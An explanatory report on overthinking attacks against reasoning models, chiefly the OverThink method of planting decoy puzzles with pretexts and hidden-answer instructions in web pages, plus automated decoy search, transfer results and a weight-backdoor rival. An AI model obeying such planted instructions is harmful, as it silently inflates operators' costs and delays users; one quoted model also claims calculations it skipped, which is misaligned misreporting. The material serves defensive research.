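# Overthinking and sink-task attacks on reasoning language models

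## How reasoning models spend tokens and how an attacker can make them spend more

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate working before it gives its final answer. The working can run from a few paragraphs to tens of thousands of words, and all of it costs money. An overthinking attack tries to make the working much longer than the task needs. The attacker may reword the question, tamper with the model, or leave a puzzle in a web page or file that the model will read while working for someone else. The user often still gets the right answer, as many of the attackers in this literature intend.

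### Reasoning tokens and the bill

Language models read and write text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. A reasoning model's intermediate working consists of reasoning tokens, in which it breaks the problem into parts, tries approaches, checks results and abandons lines that fail. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the planted-puzzle attack, lists this ability to spot an error and return to the last sound step among the main reasons longer reasoning helps.

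According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a single response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on how complex the problem is. Developers can ask for more or less effort, but Anthropic's equivalent guide, *Thinking*, describes the effort setting as soft guidance. Only a cap on total output is strict. On several of Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, developers cannot switch reasoning off. The length of the reasoning therefore depends largely on the model's input, and anyone who controls part of that input has some control over the length.

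Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic returns the raw reasoning. Both offer a summary instead, which OpenAI and Anthropic's newer models provide only on request. Kumar and colleagues say the reasoning is hidden because it might distract users and because competitors could use it to train their own models. Developers do receive a count of reasoning tokens. In a sample usage record from OpenAI, a request with 75 input tokens produced 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning and 162 were the visible reply. A developer who watches these records can notice an unusually large bill, but someone using a finished product ordinarily sees only the reply and how long it took.

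Both companies charge for reasoning tokens at the output rate, whether or not anyone gets to read them. The cost of one call to the model is therefore

C = (input tokens × input price) + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price.

For GPT-5.5 Pro, an earlier and unusually expensive OpenAI model, Kumar and colleagues quote $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens. At those prices a call shaped like OpenAI's sample record would cost about 32 cents, and reasoning would account for 28 of them. Suppose an attacker made the reasoning ten times longer and changed nothing else. The call would then cost about $2.81, a little under nine times as much, because the input and the visible answer cost what they did before. (Papers usually report the tenfold figure, the inflation factor: reasoning tokens under attack divided by reasoning tokens without it.)

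The cap on output limits the damage, but it covers reasoning and answer together, so a model can use up the whole allowance before it starts the answer. OpenAI warns developers that they may then pay for the input and the reasoning without receiving a visible response.

Who pays for the extra tokens depends on the product. A company that builds an application on someone else's model pays the model provider by the token, but its own customers usually pay a flat subscription or nothing, so the company absorbs the cost of the extra reasoning. A provider that runs its own chat service absorbs the cost directly. A programmer who runs a coding agent on a metered account pays personally. Users on a flat plan wait longer for answers, and other users may too, because unusually long generations can delay requests queued behind them, as Kumar and colleagues point out.

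### Attacks on availability

Most research on fooling neural networks concerns integrity, meaning whether the output is correct. An attacker alters a picture so that a classifier mislabels it, or persuades a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. Availability is whether the system delivers its output in reasonable time and at a tolerable cost. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) takes this distinction from the US standards agency NIST and classifies attacks that inflate computation as attacks on availability. Such an attack can leave the output unchanged, so a monitor that checks only whether answers are right may miss it.

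The familiar attack on availability is the flood, in which thousands of machines send requests until a server fails. Operators respond by limiting the rate and size of requests. Those defences do little against an attack that makes each request trigger a large amount of work because, as Gu and colleagues stress, a single well-formed input of ordinary length can be enough.

An attacker has two practical reasons to keep the victim's answers correct. First, users would report a wrong answer, but they rarely inspect the reasoning. Second, errors tend to stop the extra token use. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) note in *OTora*, a study of these attacks on agents, that a wrong action often triggers early termination, a fallback or a refusal, each of which saves the operator money. This report uses the term "answer preservation" for the requirement that the user still gets the correct, normal-looking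 answer. Not every attack meets this requirement or tries to.

### How the attack reaches the model, and what the attacker knows

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it does not reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this. The attacker either writes hostile instructions into the prompt itself (direct injection) or puts them in material the model will fetch later, such as a web page, email, code repository or shared document (indirect injection). In the indirect case, a user's innocent question leads the application to retrieve the hostile text along with the facts. The OpenAI paper *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested a conventional indirect injection by giving a model factual questions and a web page that contained both the answer and instructions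 to reply "COMPROMISED" instead. An overthinking attack can use the same route to make the model spend more tokens without changing its reply.

Indirect injection matters here because it makes other people pay for the attack. An attacker who sends a costly question through their own metered account is billed for it, but if they alter a popular page instead, the operators of every application that reads the page pay. The attacker never has to contact the model's provider.

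Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they assume. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. This is realistic for models that anyone can download. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and observe what comes back. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) adds a weaker position, the blind adversary, who cannot query the target and has to prepare an input on another model and hope that it transfers. A person who edits a web page without knowing which applications will read it is close to being a blind adversary.

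### The agent's loop

A chatbot often runs the model once per question, while an agent runs it many times. The standard pattern comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text in which the model works out what to do next, and it has no effect on the outside world. An action does affect the outside world, for example by searching Wikipedia, clicking a button or running a program. An observation is whatever the action returns.

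Suppose an agent is asked which of two novelists was born first. It reasons that it needs the first birth date and searches for it. After reading the passage the search returns, it reasons that it now needs the second date and searches again. It then reads the second passage, compares the dates, and answers. This takes three calls to the model. Each call is a decision step, in which the model reads the history so far, reasons, and picks an action or an answer. The sequence of all decision steps and tool results is the trajectory.

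Yao and colleagues write the context at step t as c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), where each o is an observation and each a an action, and they append the thoughts to this record. Everything the agent has seen or written therefore remains available to later steps. In OpenAI's illustration of a conversation with a reasoning model, however, the reasoning tokens drop out after each turn, while the inputs and visible outputs stay. For tasks that involve tools, OpenAI recommends that developers pass the reasoning back between calls, and Anthropic requires it.

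The cost of a trajectory is the total cost of its steps. The input cost tends to grow with each step because each call includes a longer history, while the reasoning cost can vary widely from step to step. The total can be considerable even without an attacker. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's o1 as a coding agent on a benchmark of real software faults. It fixed 29.1% of them for $1,400 at high reasoning effort and 21.0% for $400 at low effort.

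### From hash tables to nerd sniping

The idea of attacking a program by making it do extra work is older than language models. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, observed that many common programs are fast on average but very slow on rare inputs, which an attacker can supply. Their main target was the hash table, which sorts items into many small buckets so a program can find each one quickly. If an attacker picks items that all fall into the same bucket, the program has to scan every earlier item before it adds a new one, so the total work for n items grows with n² instead of n. They prepared such a list for the programming language Perl, and it took almost two hours to load. A version of Perl with a different hash function loaded the same list in two seconds. With less bandwidth than a dial-up modem uses, they also overloaded a dedicated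 network-monitoring server, which was dropping as much as 71% of its traffic after six minutes.

Shumailov and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks, in what they believed was the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a system. Their sponge examples are inputs that use as much energy and time as possible for their size, with no attempt to keep the output useful. Against language models, the attacks partly exploited the way text splits into tokens. "Athazagoraphobia" makes four tokens, but seven with one wrong letter. A translation model also keeps generating until it produces an end marker, so a strange input can cause a long output. Energy use and delay frequently rose by a factor of 30, and a 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from one millisecond to six seconds.

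Reasoning models give an attacker more to exploit because they produce unnecessarily long output even without an attack. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that several early reasoning models used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional models to reach the same answer to 2+3. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions in a 901-token response, although the first solution was correct and took only 39 tokens. On three sets of mathematics problems, when QwQ-32B-Preview or DeepSeek-R1 reached the correct answer, the first solution already contained it more than 92% of the time. Both models also produced more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones.

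Those models date from 2024, but newer ones do the same. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) stopped the reasoning of newer open models at successive points and forced an answer at each. They distinguish verbose overthinking, where the model continues past a correct answer and keeps it, from harmful overthinking, where it continues and ends up wrong. Stopping at the first correct point would have raised accuracy by nearly ten percentage points on average. This is an upper bound, because identifying that point requires knowing the correct answer. The result still suggests that an attacker who lengthens reasoning may sometimes unintentionally make the answer wrong.

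In a January 2025 paper, Zaremba and colleagues proposed that an attacker might deliberately cause a reasoning model to think unproductively, a failure they named "nerd sniping". Their main result was that letting o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer made most attacks aimed at a wrong or forbidden output succeed less often, in many cases almost never. But at every requested level of effort except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of instances with the longest reasoning than on instances with reasoning of median length. The extra text seemed to come from unproductive loops.

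This evidence is only suggestive, because a confusing prompt could cause both the long reasoning and the wrong output. "Success" here also meant a corrupted answer, so the result concerns integrity; nobody was yet measuring the cost. The paper offers nerd sniping mainly as a hypothesis about future attacks, although an automated attacker that repeatedly prompted a language model for new attack ideas sometimes came up with distraction on its own. The following month, Kumar and colleagues released the first version of OverThink, an attack meant to raise cost while keeping the answer correct.

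### Overthinking attacks, sink tasks and decoys

An overthinking attack is an input, a planted text or a tampered model meant to make reasoning much longer than the task needs. Without that intent, long reasoning is not an attack, whether it comes from a user's hard question or from a model adding two and three in 13 ways.

A sink task is a harmless-looking problem, such as a Sudoku, meant to use up a model's reasoning tokens. It contains nothing that safety filters ordinarily look for, and a model that solves it is behaving as trained. A decoy is a sink task planted beside an unrelated question. For example, a user asks about a historical event, and the page with the answer also contains a Sudoku.

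## OverThink: how a puzzle planted in a web page is chosen and built

Kumar and colleagues designed OverThink to get around two problems with planting a puzzle, such as a Sudoku, in a web page. A reasoning model may skip the puzzle because it has nothing to do with the user's question, or it may solve the puzzle and print the solution in its reply, where the user will see it. The current version of their paper dates from 2026.

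### What the attacker can do and wants to achieve

OverThink is an indirect prompt injection that needs only black-box access. The attacker plants a decoy puzzle in some of the web pages, forum posts or emails that an application reads, and tests it on the application's model or, if that isn't possible, on a substitute. Kumar and colleagues consider both attackers who know roughly what the user will ask and attackers who have no idea. In either case, the attack only affects questions that lead the application to consult outside sources. For example, it can affect a request to summarise opinions about a company's shares, but not a request for a story about unicorns.

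Write q for the user's question and z for the outside material, which the paper calls the context. The model turns these into reasoning tokens r followed by an answer y. The attacker replaces z with an altered version z*, which leads to reasoning r* and answer y*, and chooses it so that

z* = argmax over z̃ of E[ ‖r*‖ given that y* ≈ y ].

Here z̃ is any altered version of the context, and ‖r*‖ is the length of the reasoning in tokens. The attacker looks for the alteration that makes the reasoning longest on average while keeping the answer about the same. The formula uses an average (E) because a model rarely reasons for exactly the same length twice on the same input.

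Taken literally, the condition in the formula averages only over runs in which the answer was preserved, so a page that spoiled nine answers in ten could still score well on the tenth. Kumar and colleagues prevent this by restricting z̃ to versions that preserve the answer. They also require that the answer contain nothing about the planted material.

The attacker does not need to hide the decoy from people reading the page. Kumar and colleagues expect human visitors to dismiss it as the usual internet junk, like clickbait or hidden advertising. They concede that a defender who knows about the attack could easily find the decoy.

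### Which puzzles use the most reasoning

To choose their decoys, Kumar and colleagues gave six types of problem to three reasoning models and counted the reasoning tokens.

| Type of problem | o1 | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20,588 | 25,561 | 17,092 | 21,080 |
| Markov decision process | 13,331 | 14,400 | 17,067 | 14,932 |
| ARC | 14,170 | 9,978 | 9,452 | 11,200 |
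| 2024 Mathematical Olympiad | 6,259 | 7,916 | 12,595 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench | 1,645 | 800 | 3,646 | 2,030 |
| Quantum questions | 550 | 883 | 2,959 | 1,464 |

In an ARC problem, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. SimpleBench consists of trick questions about everyday situations.

A problem's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to how many tokens a model will use on it. The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, yet the models used less than half as many tokens on its problems as on Sudokus, and about a fourteenth as many on the quantum questions. The exact order matters less, because the averages cover only ten decoy problems per model and the middle of the ranking varies between models. DeepSeek-R1 used almost the same number of tokens on Markov decision processes as on Sudokus,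 and more on the Olympiad than on ARC.

A Markov decision process is a standard mathematical description of someone who moves between a handful of states and collects a reward at each move. The next state depends only on the present state and the choice made there. The usual task is to estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward expected from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose each reward counts half as much as the one before, and a recorded run starts in state A and collects 4, then 2, then 8. The estimated value of A from this run is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. With several recorded runs, the estimate is the average of their sums.

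One of the OverThink decoys has three states and four recorded runs of six to eight moves. To estimate the three values by the simplest method, a model has to work out a dozen of these sums and average them. This is school-level arithmetic, but it is long, and a mistake anywhere changes the result.

### Why small steps add up to long reasoning

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the best decoys consist of many small steps, each of which the model can check against a clear criterion. The model repeatedly takes a step, checks it, finds a mistake and goes back. The token counts fit this explanation but cannot establish it, because the six types of problem differ in many other ways. Other researchers have measured the number of steps and the amounts of backtracking and checking separately.

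The evidence on the number of steps is the best. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, described reasoning tasks as simple machines that read their input one symbol at a time and move between a fixed set of states. For example, a machine that decides whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s needs only two states, "even" and "odd", but takes one step per bit. This let them make a task longer without adding states, or add states without making it longer. For each model and task they then found the reasoning length at which answers were most often correct. Averaged over 11 models, that length had a correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps and only 0.23 with the number of states. (The second figure varied widely between models, from −0.88 to 0.84.)

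Models' actual reasoning lengths show a similar pattern, though a model does not necessarily choose the most accurate length. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) tested models on Tents, a puzzle in which the player places tents beside trees on a grid to match a given total for each row and column. On the puzzles they solved, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini used reasoning tokens roughly in proportion to the number of squares. A short conventional program can solve Tents in time proportional to the size of the grid, so larger puzzles take more steps but do not need a cleverer method.

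The evidence for backtracking is less direct. *ZebraLogic* (2025) measured the difficulty of logic puzzles by running a conventional solver, Z3, and counting its conflicts, the points where its assumptions contradict each other and it has to backtrack. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview used about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict. Beyond 30 conflicts, the token count levelled off. The steady ratio would make sense if the model backtracks where the solver does. But puzzles with more conflicts are probably also longer, and o1-preview's reasoning was hidden, so the study could not check for backtracking directly.

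Checking is easier to observe in open models, whose reasoning anyone can read. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) broke the reasoning on grid puzzles into individual claims and recorded which followed from which, so they could separate the claims that led to the solution from those that only verified it. Longer reasoning contained more verification relative to the work that produced the solution, and they conclude that extra tokens go mainly to checking. The pattern also appears outside puzzles. According to *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), between 32% and 67% of reasoning tokens on several hard science and mathematics benchmarks came after the model's answer last changed.

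These studies support most of the hypothesis. Long chains of simple steps produce long reasoning, and much of the length is checking, though nobody has shown that backtracking in particular explains why Sudoku ranks first in the table. In all these studies, the puzzle was also the model's only task. A decoy appears alongside a user's question, so it can lengthen the reasoning only if the model starts working on it.

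Sudoku itself is not hard for computers. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) trained a specialised network that solved 99.999% of 422,786 difficult Sudokus with only 800,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of a language model's size. A reasoning model uses thousands of tokens on the same kind of puzzle because it writes its deductions out as text.

### When a harder puzzle costs less

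Planting the largest puzzle available could backfire on an attacker, because reasoning models sometimes use fewer tokens once a puzzle gets too large, as several researchers found in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. As the puzzles grew, the models used more reasoning tokens, until their accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. Around that point they began to use fewer tokens, although most runs were well short of the length limit. The drop in tokens was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Estermann and Wattenhofer had already seen o3-mini's effort on Tents peak at about 100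 squares and then decline, but they did not find a decline in the other models they tested.

The reason for the fall in token use is disputed. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed to limits on output length. If a model rewrote the full list of moves at every step, at ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi with eight discs would need more than 320,000 tokens, far above the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. But *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a retest in which no model ran out of room even with 30,000 tokens, so the models were evidently writing far less than that. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests instead that the models implicitly recognised they could not finish. It also notes that some of the original River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The dispute matters little to an attacker,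 because an oversized puzzle used fewer tokens whatever the cause.

More recent models are less consistent. Berdoz and colleagues tested four models on 21 puzzles at four levels of difficulty, and none used fewer tokens on average at the hardest level. GPT-5's average rose from 4,154 tokens on trivial puzzles to 19,862 on the hardest, of which it solved only 5.7%. Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, averaged 61,307 tokens on the hardest puzzles and solved 1% of them. Token use could still have fallen on some of the 21 puzzles, but a model can clearly use many tokens on a puzzle it will fail to solve.

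Models can also use many tokens even when they put much less effort into harder problems. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens on failed attempts at the easiest level of problem and 73,900 at the hardest. The study attributes this drop to models abandoning individual lines of attack sooner when problems are hard. Even the lower figure is more than three times what the models tested by Kumar and colleagues used on a Sudoku. Models can also give up late. *TopoBench* (2026) examined 900 attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 at puzzles about paths and regions on grids. Every attempt in which the model openly gave up had already used at least 22,305 tokens, and these attempts were on average 23% longer than other failures.

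The greater risk for the attacker is that the model never starts on the decoy. Kumar and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of a model that was asked to name the murderer in a short mystery story and found an elaborate Markov decision process in the text. The model wrote that the full calculations would be extremely lengthy, assumed that it had done them and that the results agreed, and moved on to the murder. This is one example, but it shows why a decoy has to be long and still look manageable.

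The number of tokens a puzzle takes also depends heavily on the model. On the hardest puzzles that Berdoz and colleagues set, Kimi K2 used about three times as many tokens as GPT-5. The averages from o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are therefore a guide to which features make a puzzle take more tokens, but probably a poor estimate of how many a current model would use on a particular Sudoku.

### Giving the model a reason to solve the decoy

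According to Kumar and colleagues, reasoning models are fairly good at detecting that a decoy puzzle is irrelevant. The planted text therefore has to include an instruction to solve the puzzle, and it works better if it gives a plausible reason for doing so. It must also keep the solution out of the model's reply.

OverThink's planted text usually instructs the model to include one of two harmless words in its answer, depending on the puzzle's result, and not to mention the puzzle. The model has to finish the calculation to choose the right word, but the user sees only an ordinary sentence. A pretext makes the request seem less strange. In one version, the word is presented as festive fun for the user. In another, a teacher supposedly wants students to work out the answer to their homework from a single clue.

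The pretext does not always work. Given one version of the decoy with the same murder mystery, a model wrote that the request looked like an attempt to get it to do something unusual, then solved the mystery from the story alone. Given a simpler version, it wrote that the prompt was strange but carried out the whole calculation. The simpler version also asked for one method of calculation instead of several, so it is hard to tell whether the wording or the mathematics made the difference.

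In a longer example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked to name the first animal to land on the moon (none has). It used 2,228 tokens without the attack and 8,717 with it. In the longer reasoning, the model repeatedly describes the planted instruction as the user's own, which is the confusion that prompt injection relies on. It also goes back and forth over how the two tasks fit together before it begins the calculation, so some of the extra tokens went on reconciling the decoy with the question rather than solving the decoy. An attacker gets these tokens with any puzzle, as long as the model takes the instruction seriously.

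To check whether the decoy stayed hidden, Kumar and colleagues scored each answer 1 if it used only material relevant to the question, 0.5 if it also used material from the decoy, and 0 if it used only material from the decoy. One answer about the identity of the Zodiac killer, which called the case "a true enigma", scored 1. Another scored 0.5 because it included estimated state values. The score misses some things a user might notice. When the researchers gave a chatbot an altered document about Mars landings, it correctly replied that no human had landed there, then added "in a fun twist, true". A reader would probably find that odd but might not report it.

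### Generic and context-specific placement

Kumar and colleagues place the decoy puzzle in two ways. In generic placement, which they call context-agnostic, the attacker uses one block of text that can be added to any page, without trying to make it blend in. In context-specific placement, which they call context-aware, the attacker rewrites part of the page so that the puzzle seems relevant to the user's question.

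OverThink illustrates both with the question of what year the first human landed on Mars, which falsely assumes that someone has. Given the original Wikipedia article about human missions to Mars, the model uses 384 reasoning tokens and replies that nobody has landed there yet.

For generic placement, the attacker puts a Markov decision process at the top of the article, with an instruction to solve it before answering and to include one of two words in the answer, depending on the result. The model uses 10,624 reasoning tokens, nearly 28 times as many as before, and still answers that no person has landed on Mars. At the $60 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for o1, the extra reasoning would cost about 61 cents.

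For context-specific placement, the attacker adds a passage about how landing simulations help astronauts prepare. The attacker then claims in the passage that answers to questions about Mars landings depend on the output of such a simulation, and that anyone without access to one can get the output by solving a Markov decision process. The model uses 5,888 tokens, about 15 times the original number, and replies that humans have not been to Mars yet but that this could change.

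That last answer comes almost word for word from the attacker. The planted passage supplies two possible outputs for the simulation, and the calculation decides between them. Both correctly state that nobody has landed on Mars, so the user gets a correct answer even if the model makes a mistake in the arithmetic. But the answer is correct only because the attacker chose true outputs. With two false outputs, the same passage would be an attack on integrity, and the application would have no obvious way to tell the two versions apart.

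Context-specific placement gives the model a stronger reason to work through the decoy, because it looks like a step towards the answer. But the attacker has to know roughly what users will ask and write a new passage for each topic. When Kumar and colleagues tried to automate this writing for the first version of the paper, neither GPT-4o nor o1 produced passages that worked. A generic decoy needs no such knowledge and can go unchanged on thousands of pages, but it is conspicuous, and a defender who has seen it once can search for it. Kumar and colleagues write that generic placement also lengthens reasoning more, as it did in the Mars example, although a results table in the current version shows the opposite.

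### Searching for a better decoy

Once a hand-written decoy works, the attacker can try to improve it automatically. Kumar and colleagues do this with a search they call ICL-Evolve (ICL-Genetic in the first version of the paper). ICL stands for in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

In the algorithm as first published, the attacker shows a language model some existing decoys with their scores and asks for new variants. A program inserts each variant into the page, asks the target model a sample question, and records how long the reasoning was and whether the decoy changed the answer. Successful variants join the examples for the next round. After a set number of rounds, the program returns the highest-scoring variant.

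The current version treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown average payouts. Each pull costs money and reveals only a little about the machine, because payouts vary by chance. The gambler has to divide the money between machines that have paid well so far and machines that might be better. In OverThink, each candidate decoy is a machine, a query to the target model is a pull, and the payout is the extra reasoning.

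A decoy's effect varies widely from query to query. In an early test on five questions, a generic decoy led DeepSeek-R1 to use 2,872 reasoning tokens on average, with a spread of plus or minus 2,820. Part of that spread reflects differences between the questions, but variation this large means a mediocre decoy can look excellent on a single query.

This is one reason for the way Kumar and colleagues score the variants. The score is

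s = log₁₀(r* / r),

where r* and r are now the numbers of reasoning tokens with and without the decoy. It is the logarithm of the inflation factor, so a tenfold increase scores 1 and a hundredfold increase scores 2. Suppose a decoy that usually multiplies reasoning by 20 happens to reach 30 on one run. The raw inflation factor jumps by 10, while the score only moves from 1.30 to 1.48. The language model that writes the variants is highly sensitive to the examples in its prompt, and the logarithm stops it from following every lucky run. A decoy that makes no difference scores 0, and one that shortens the reasoning scores below 0. The program discards the negative cases because earlier research on similar methods had found that bad examples make the next attempts worse.

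The logarithm reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. The published algorithm queries the target once per variant and keeps the best result, so the winner is probably a good decoy that also got lucky. The usual remedy in bandit problems is to retest the most promising candidates, but each test requires the attacker to pay for another long response.

Kumar and colleagues also tested how much the search contributes. On o1, the hand-written generic decoy alone multiplied reasoning by 9.7, the search without that decoy as a starting point by 1.47, and the two together by 18.1. The search roughly doubled the effect of a working decoy but did not find a comparable one from scratch, so most of the attack's strength came from the researchers' choice of puzzle and pretext.

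## OverThink: what the experiments found, from question answering to coding agents

Kumar and colleagues ran their largest experiment with one hand-written decoy, a Markov decision process in generic placement. They left out the automatic search, which had roughly doubled the effect on o1, because it would have cost too much at this scale. An attacker who paid for the search could probably achieve a larger effect.

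### Question answering on nine models

The questions came from three public datasets. FreshQA tests factual knowledge with short questions, some of which rest on a false premise. Kumar and colleagues used only the questions whose answers rarely change. For each one, the model reads a Wikipedia article that is usually thousands of tokens long. SQuAD questions are also about Wikipedia articles, but the model gets only a passage of about 118 tokens on average. MuSR tests reasoning over a story of about 900 tokens. The model has to name a murderer, use what several characters saw to work out where an object is, or assign people to jobs that suit them.

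OverThink used 100 questions each from FreshQA and SQuAD. MuSR contains 756 puzzles, and every accuracy the paper reports for it is an even percentage, which would fit 50 puzzles per task. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens without and with the decoy, followed by the inflation factor as printed in the paper. For MuSR, it covers only the murder mysteries.

| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | Murder mysteries | FreshQA accuracy | Murder mystery accuracy |
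|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 1,300 → 7,710 (6×) | 91% → 95% | 74% → 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 220 → 4,450 (20×) | 380 → 710 (2×) | 89% → 87% | 58% → 52% |
| o3-mini | 560 → 2,180 (4×) | 140 → 4,900 (35×) | 650 → 4,920 (8×) | 88% → 84% | 60% → 50% |
| o4-mini | 100 → 3,680 (9×) | 390 → 3,310 (36×) | 390 → 3,710 (10×) | 78% → 77% | 64% → 58% |
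| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 1,030 → 5,770 (6×) | 84% → 80% | 80% → 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) | 1,180 → 5,680 (5×) | 76% → 72% | 58% → 66% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 670 → 1,810 (3×) | 78% → 83% | 80% → 66% |
| Grok | 960 → 10,590 (11×) | 430 → 11,730 (27×) | 970 → 10,900 (11×) | 73% → 70% | 78% → 72% |
| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 (3×) | 260 → 3,490 (13×) | 800 → 3,980 (5×) | 60% → 60% | 68% → 60% |

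All nine models reasoned for longer on all three sets of questions. The best-known figure is o1's 46× increase on SQuAD. Its increase on FreshQA was 13×, though it used about as many tokens under attack on both sets. The SQuAD factor is higher because those questions need very little reasoning without the attack. At o1's output price, the extra reasoning on an average FreshQA question would cost about 39 cents.

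The rows for o4-mini and Grok need some caution. The ratios for o4-mini do not match its token counts, and its baselines for FreshQA and SQuAD appear to be swapped. Grok used the most tokens of any model, but it may have received a longer decoy. The planted text added about 340 tokens to most models' input, but nearly 4,700 to Grok's on the murder mysteries.

Accuracy mostly held steady under the attack, though less so on the harder tasks. On SQuAD, it stayed at 97% or above for every model except Grok, which fell from 100% to 90%. On FreshQA, it fell by an average of one percentage point. On the murder mysteries, eight of the nine models did worse with the decoy present, and the average loss was between five and six points. If there were 50 puzzles, a six-point drop is only three more wrong answers, so any single model's result is weak evidence. Eight drops out of nine are harder to attribute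 to chance, even though the models were given the same puzzles. The decoy probably reduces accuracy somewhat when the real question also takes sustained reasoning. Losses on the other two MuSR tasks were smaller, averaging under two points.

Decoy material rarely appeared in the answers. Contextual correctness, the score for keeping it out, was 100% in most cases. The lowest score was 93%, for DeepSeek-R1 on the murder mysteries. If every imperfect answer there scored a half, about one in seven contained decoy material.

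### How often the decoy works

A model can average many reasoning tokens by solving the decoy every time or only now and then. The first version of the paper reports the spread of the results, which helps distinguish the two cases. On FreshQA, o1 averaged 7,146 reasoning tokens under attack, plus or minus 984, so it must have worked through the decoy on most questions. The smaller o1-mini averaged 3,136, plus or minus 3,077, which suggests that it often skipped the decoy and sometimes used many tokens on it.

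DeepSeek-R1's reaction to the attack also varied by task. On MuSR's team-allocation puzzles, its token use rose from 440 to only 600, which Kumar and colleagues take as a sign of robustness on this kind of reasoning. On SQuAD, however, it used 20 times its normal number of tokens.

One outside test found the attack much less reliable. *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rival attack that hides the overthinking in the model's weights, and compares it with OverThink on mathematics problems. The target was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a much smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. With OverThink's decoy in front of the problem, reasoning exceeded twice its normal median length in only 20% of runs, compared with 94% for the rival attack. Nearly all the OverThink runs stayed under 3,000 reasoning tokens.

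Liu and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, and the setting did not favour OverThink. Mathematics problems already take long reasoning, so doubling it requires more extra tokens than it would on a trivia question. The setting also lacked a retrieved article that could make an odd instruction look like part of the material. Still, the result fits the wide spread for o1-mini, and I don't expect the averages for o1 to carry over to small open models.

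Kumar and colleagues also timed ChatGPT on the altered document about Mars landings. It took 93 seconds to reply, about eight times the 11 seconds it needed with the original. They compared only one pair of runs, but a user would notice a delay that long.

### Placement, transfer and reasoning effort

To save money, Kumar and colleagues ran several of their early comparisons on only five FreshQA questions, so those comparisons can reveal only large effects.

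Generic decoys raised o1's token count much more than context-specific ones. The model normally used 751 tokens on these questions. A hand-written context-specific decoy raised the count to 1,711, and a generic one raised it to 7,313. After the automatic search, the count was 5,850 with the context-specific decoy and 13,555 with the generic one.

The evidence from other models is less clear. DeepSeek-R1 used 1,868 tokens with the context-specific decoy and 2,872 with the generic one, but the paper gives the increases as 4.8× and 4.0×, which reverses their order. From a baseline of 711 tokens, the first should be about 2.6×. In the paper's current version, the table that favours context-specific placement covers GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Which placement makes the victim model use more tokens therefore seems to depend on the model and the wording.

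Many attackers would be unable to test on the real target, so they would need a decoy tuned on one model to work on another. Each row of this table shows the model used to tune the decoy, and each column shows the model that then received it.

| Tuned on | Used on DeepSeek-R1 | Used on o1 | Used on o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.5× | 11.4× | 4.4× |
| o1 | 12.0× | 18.1× | 6.2× |
| o1-mini | 7.5× | 2.9× | 16.8× |

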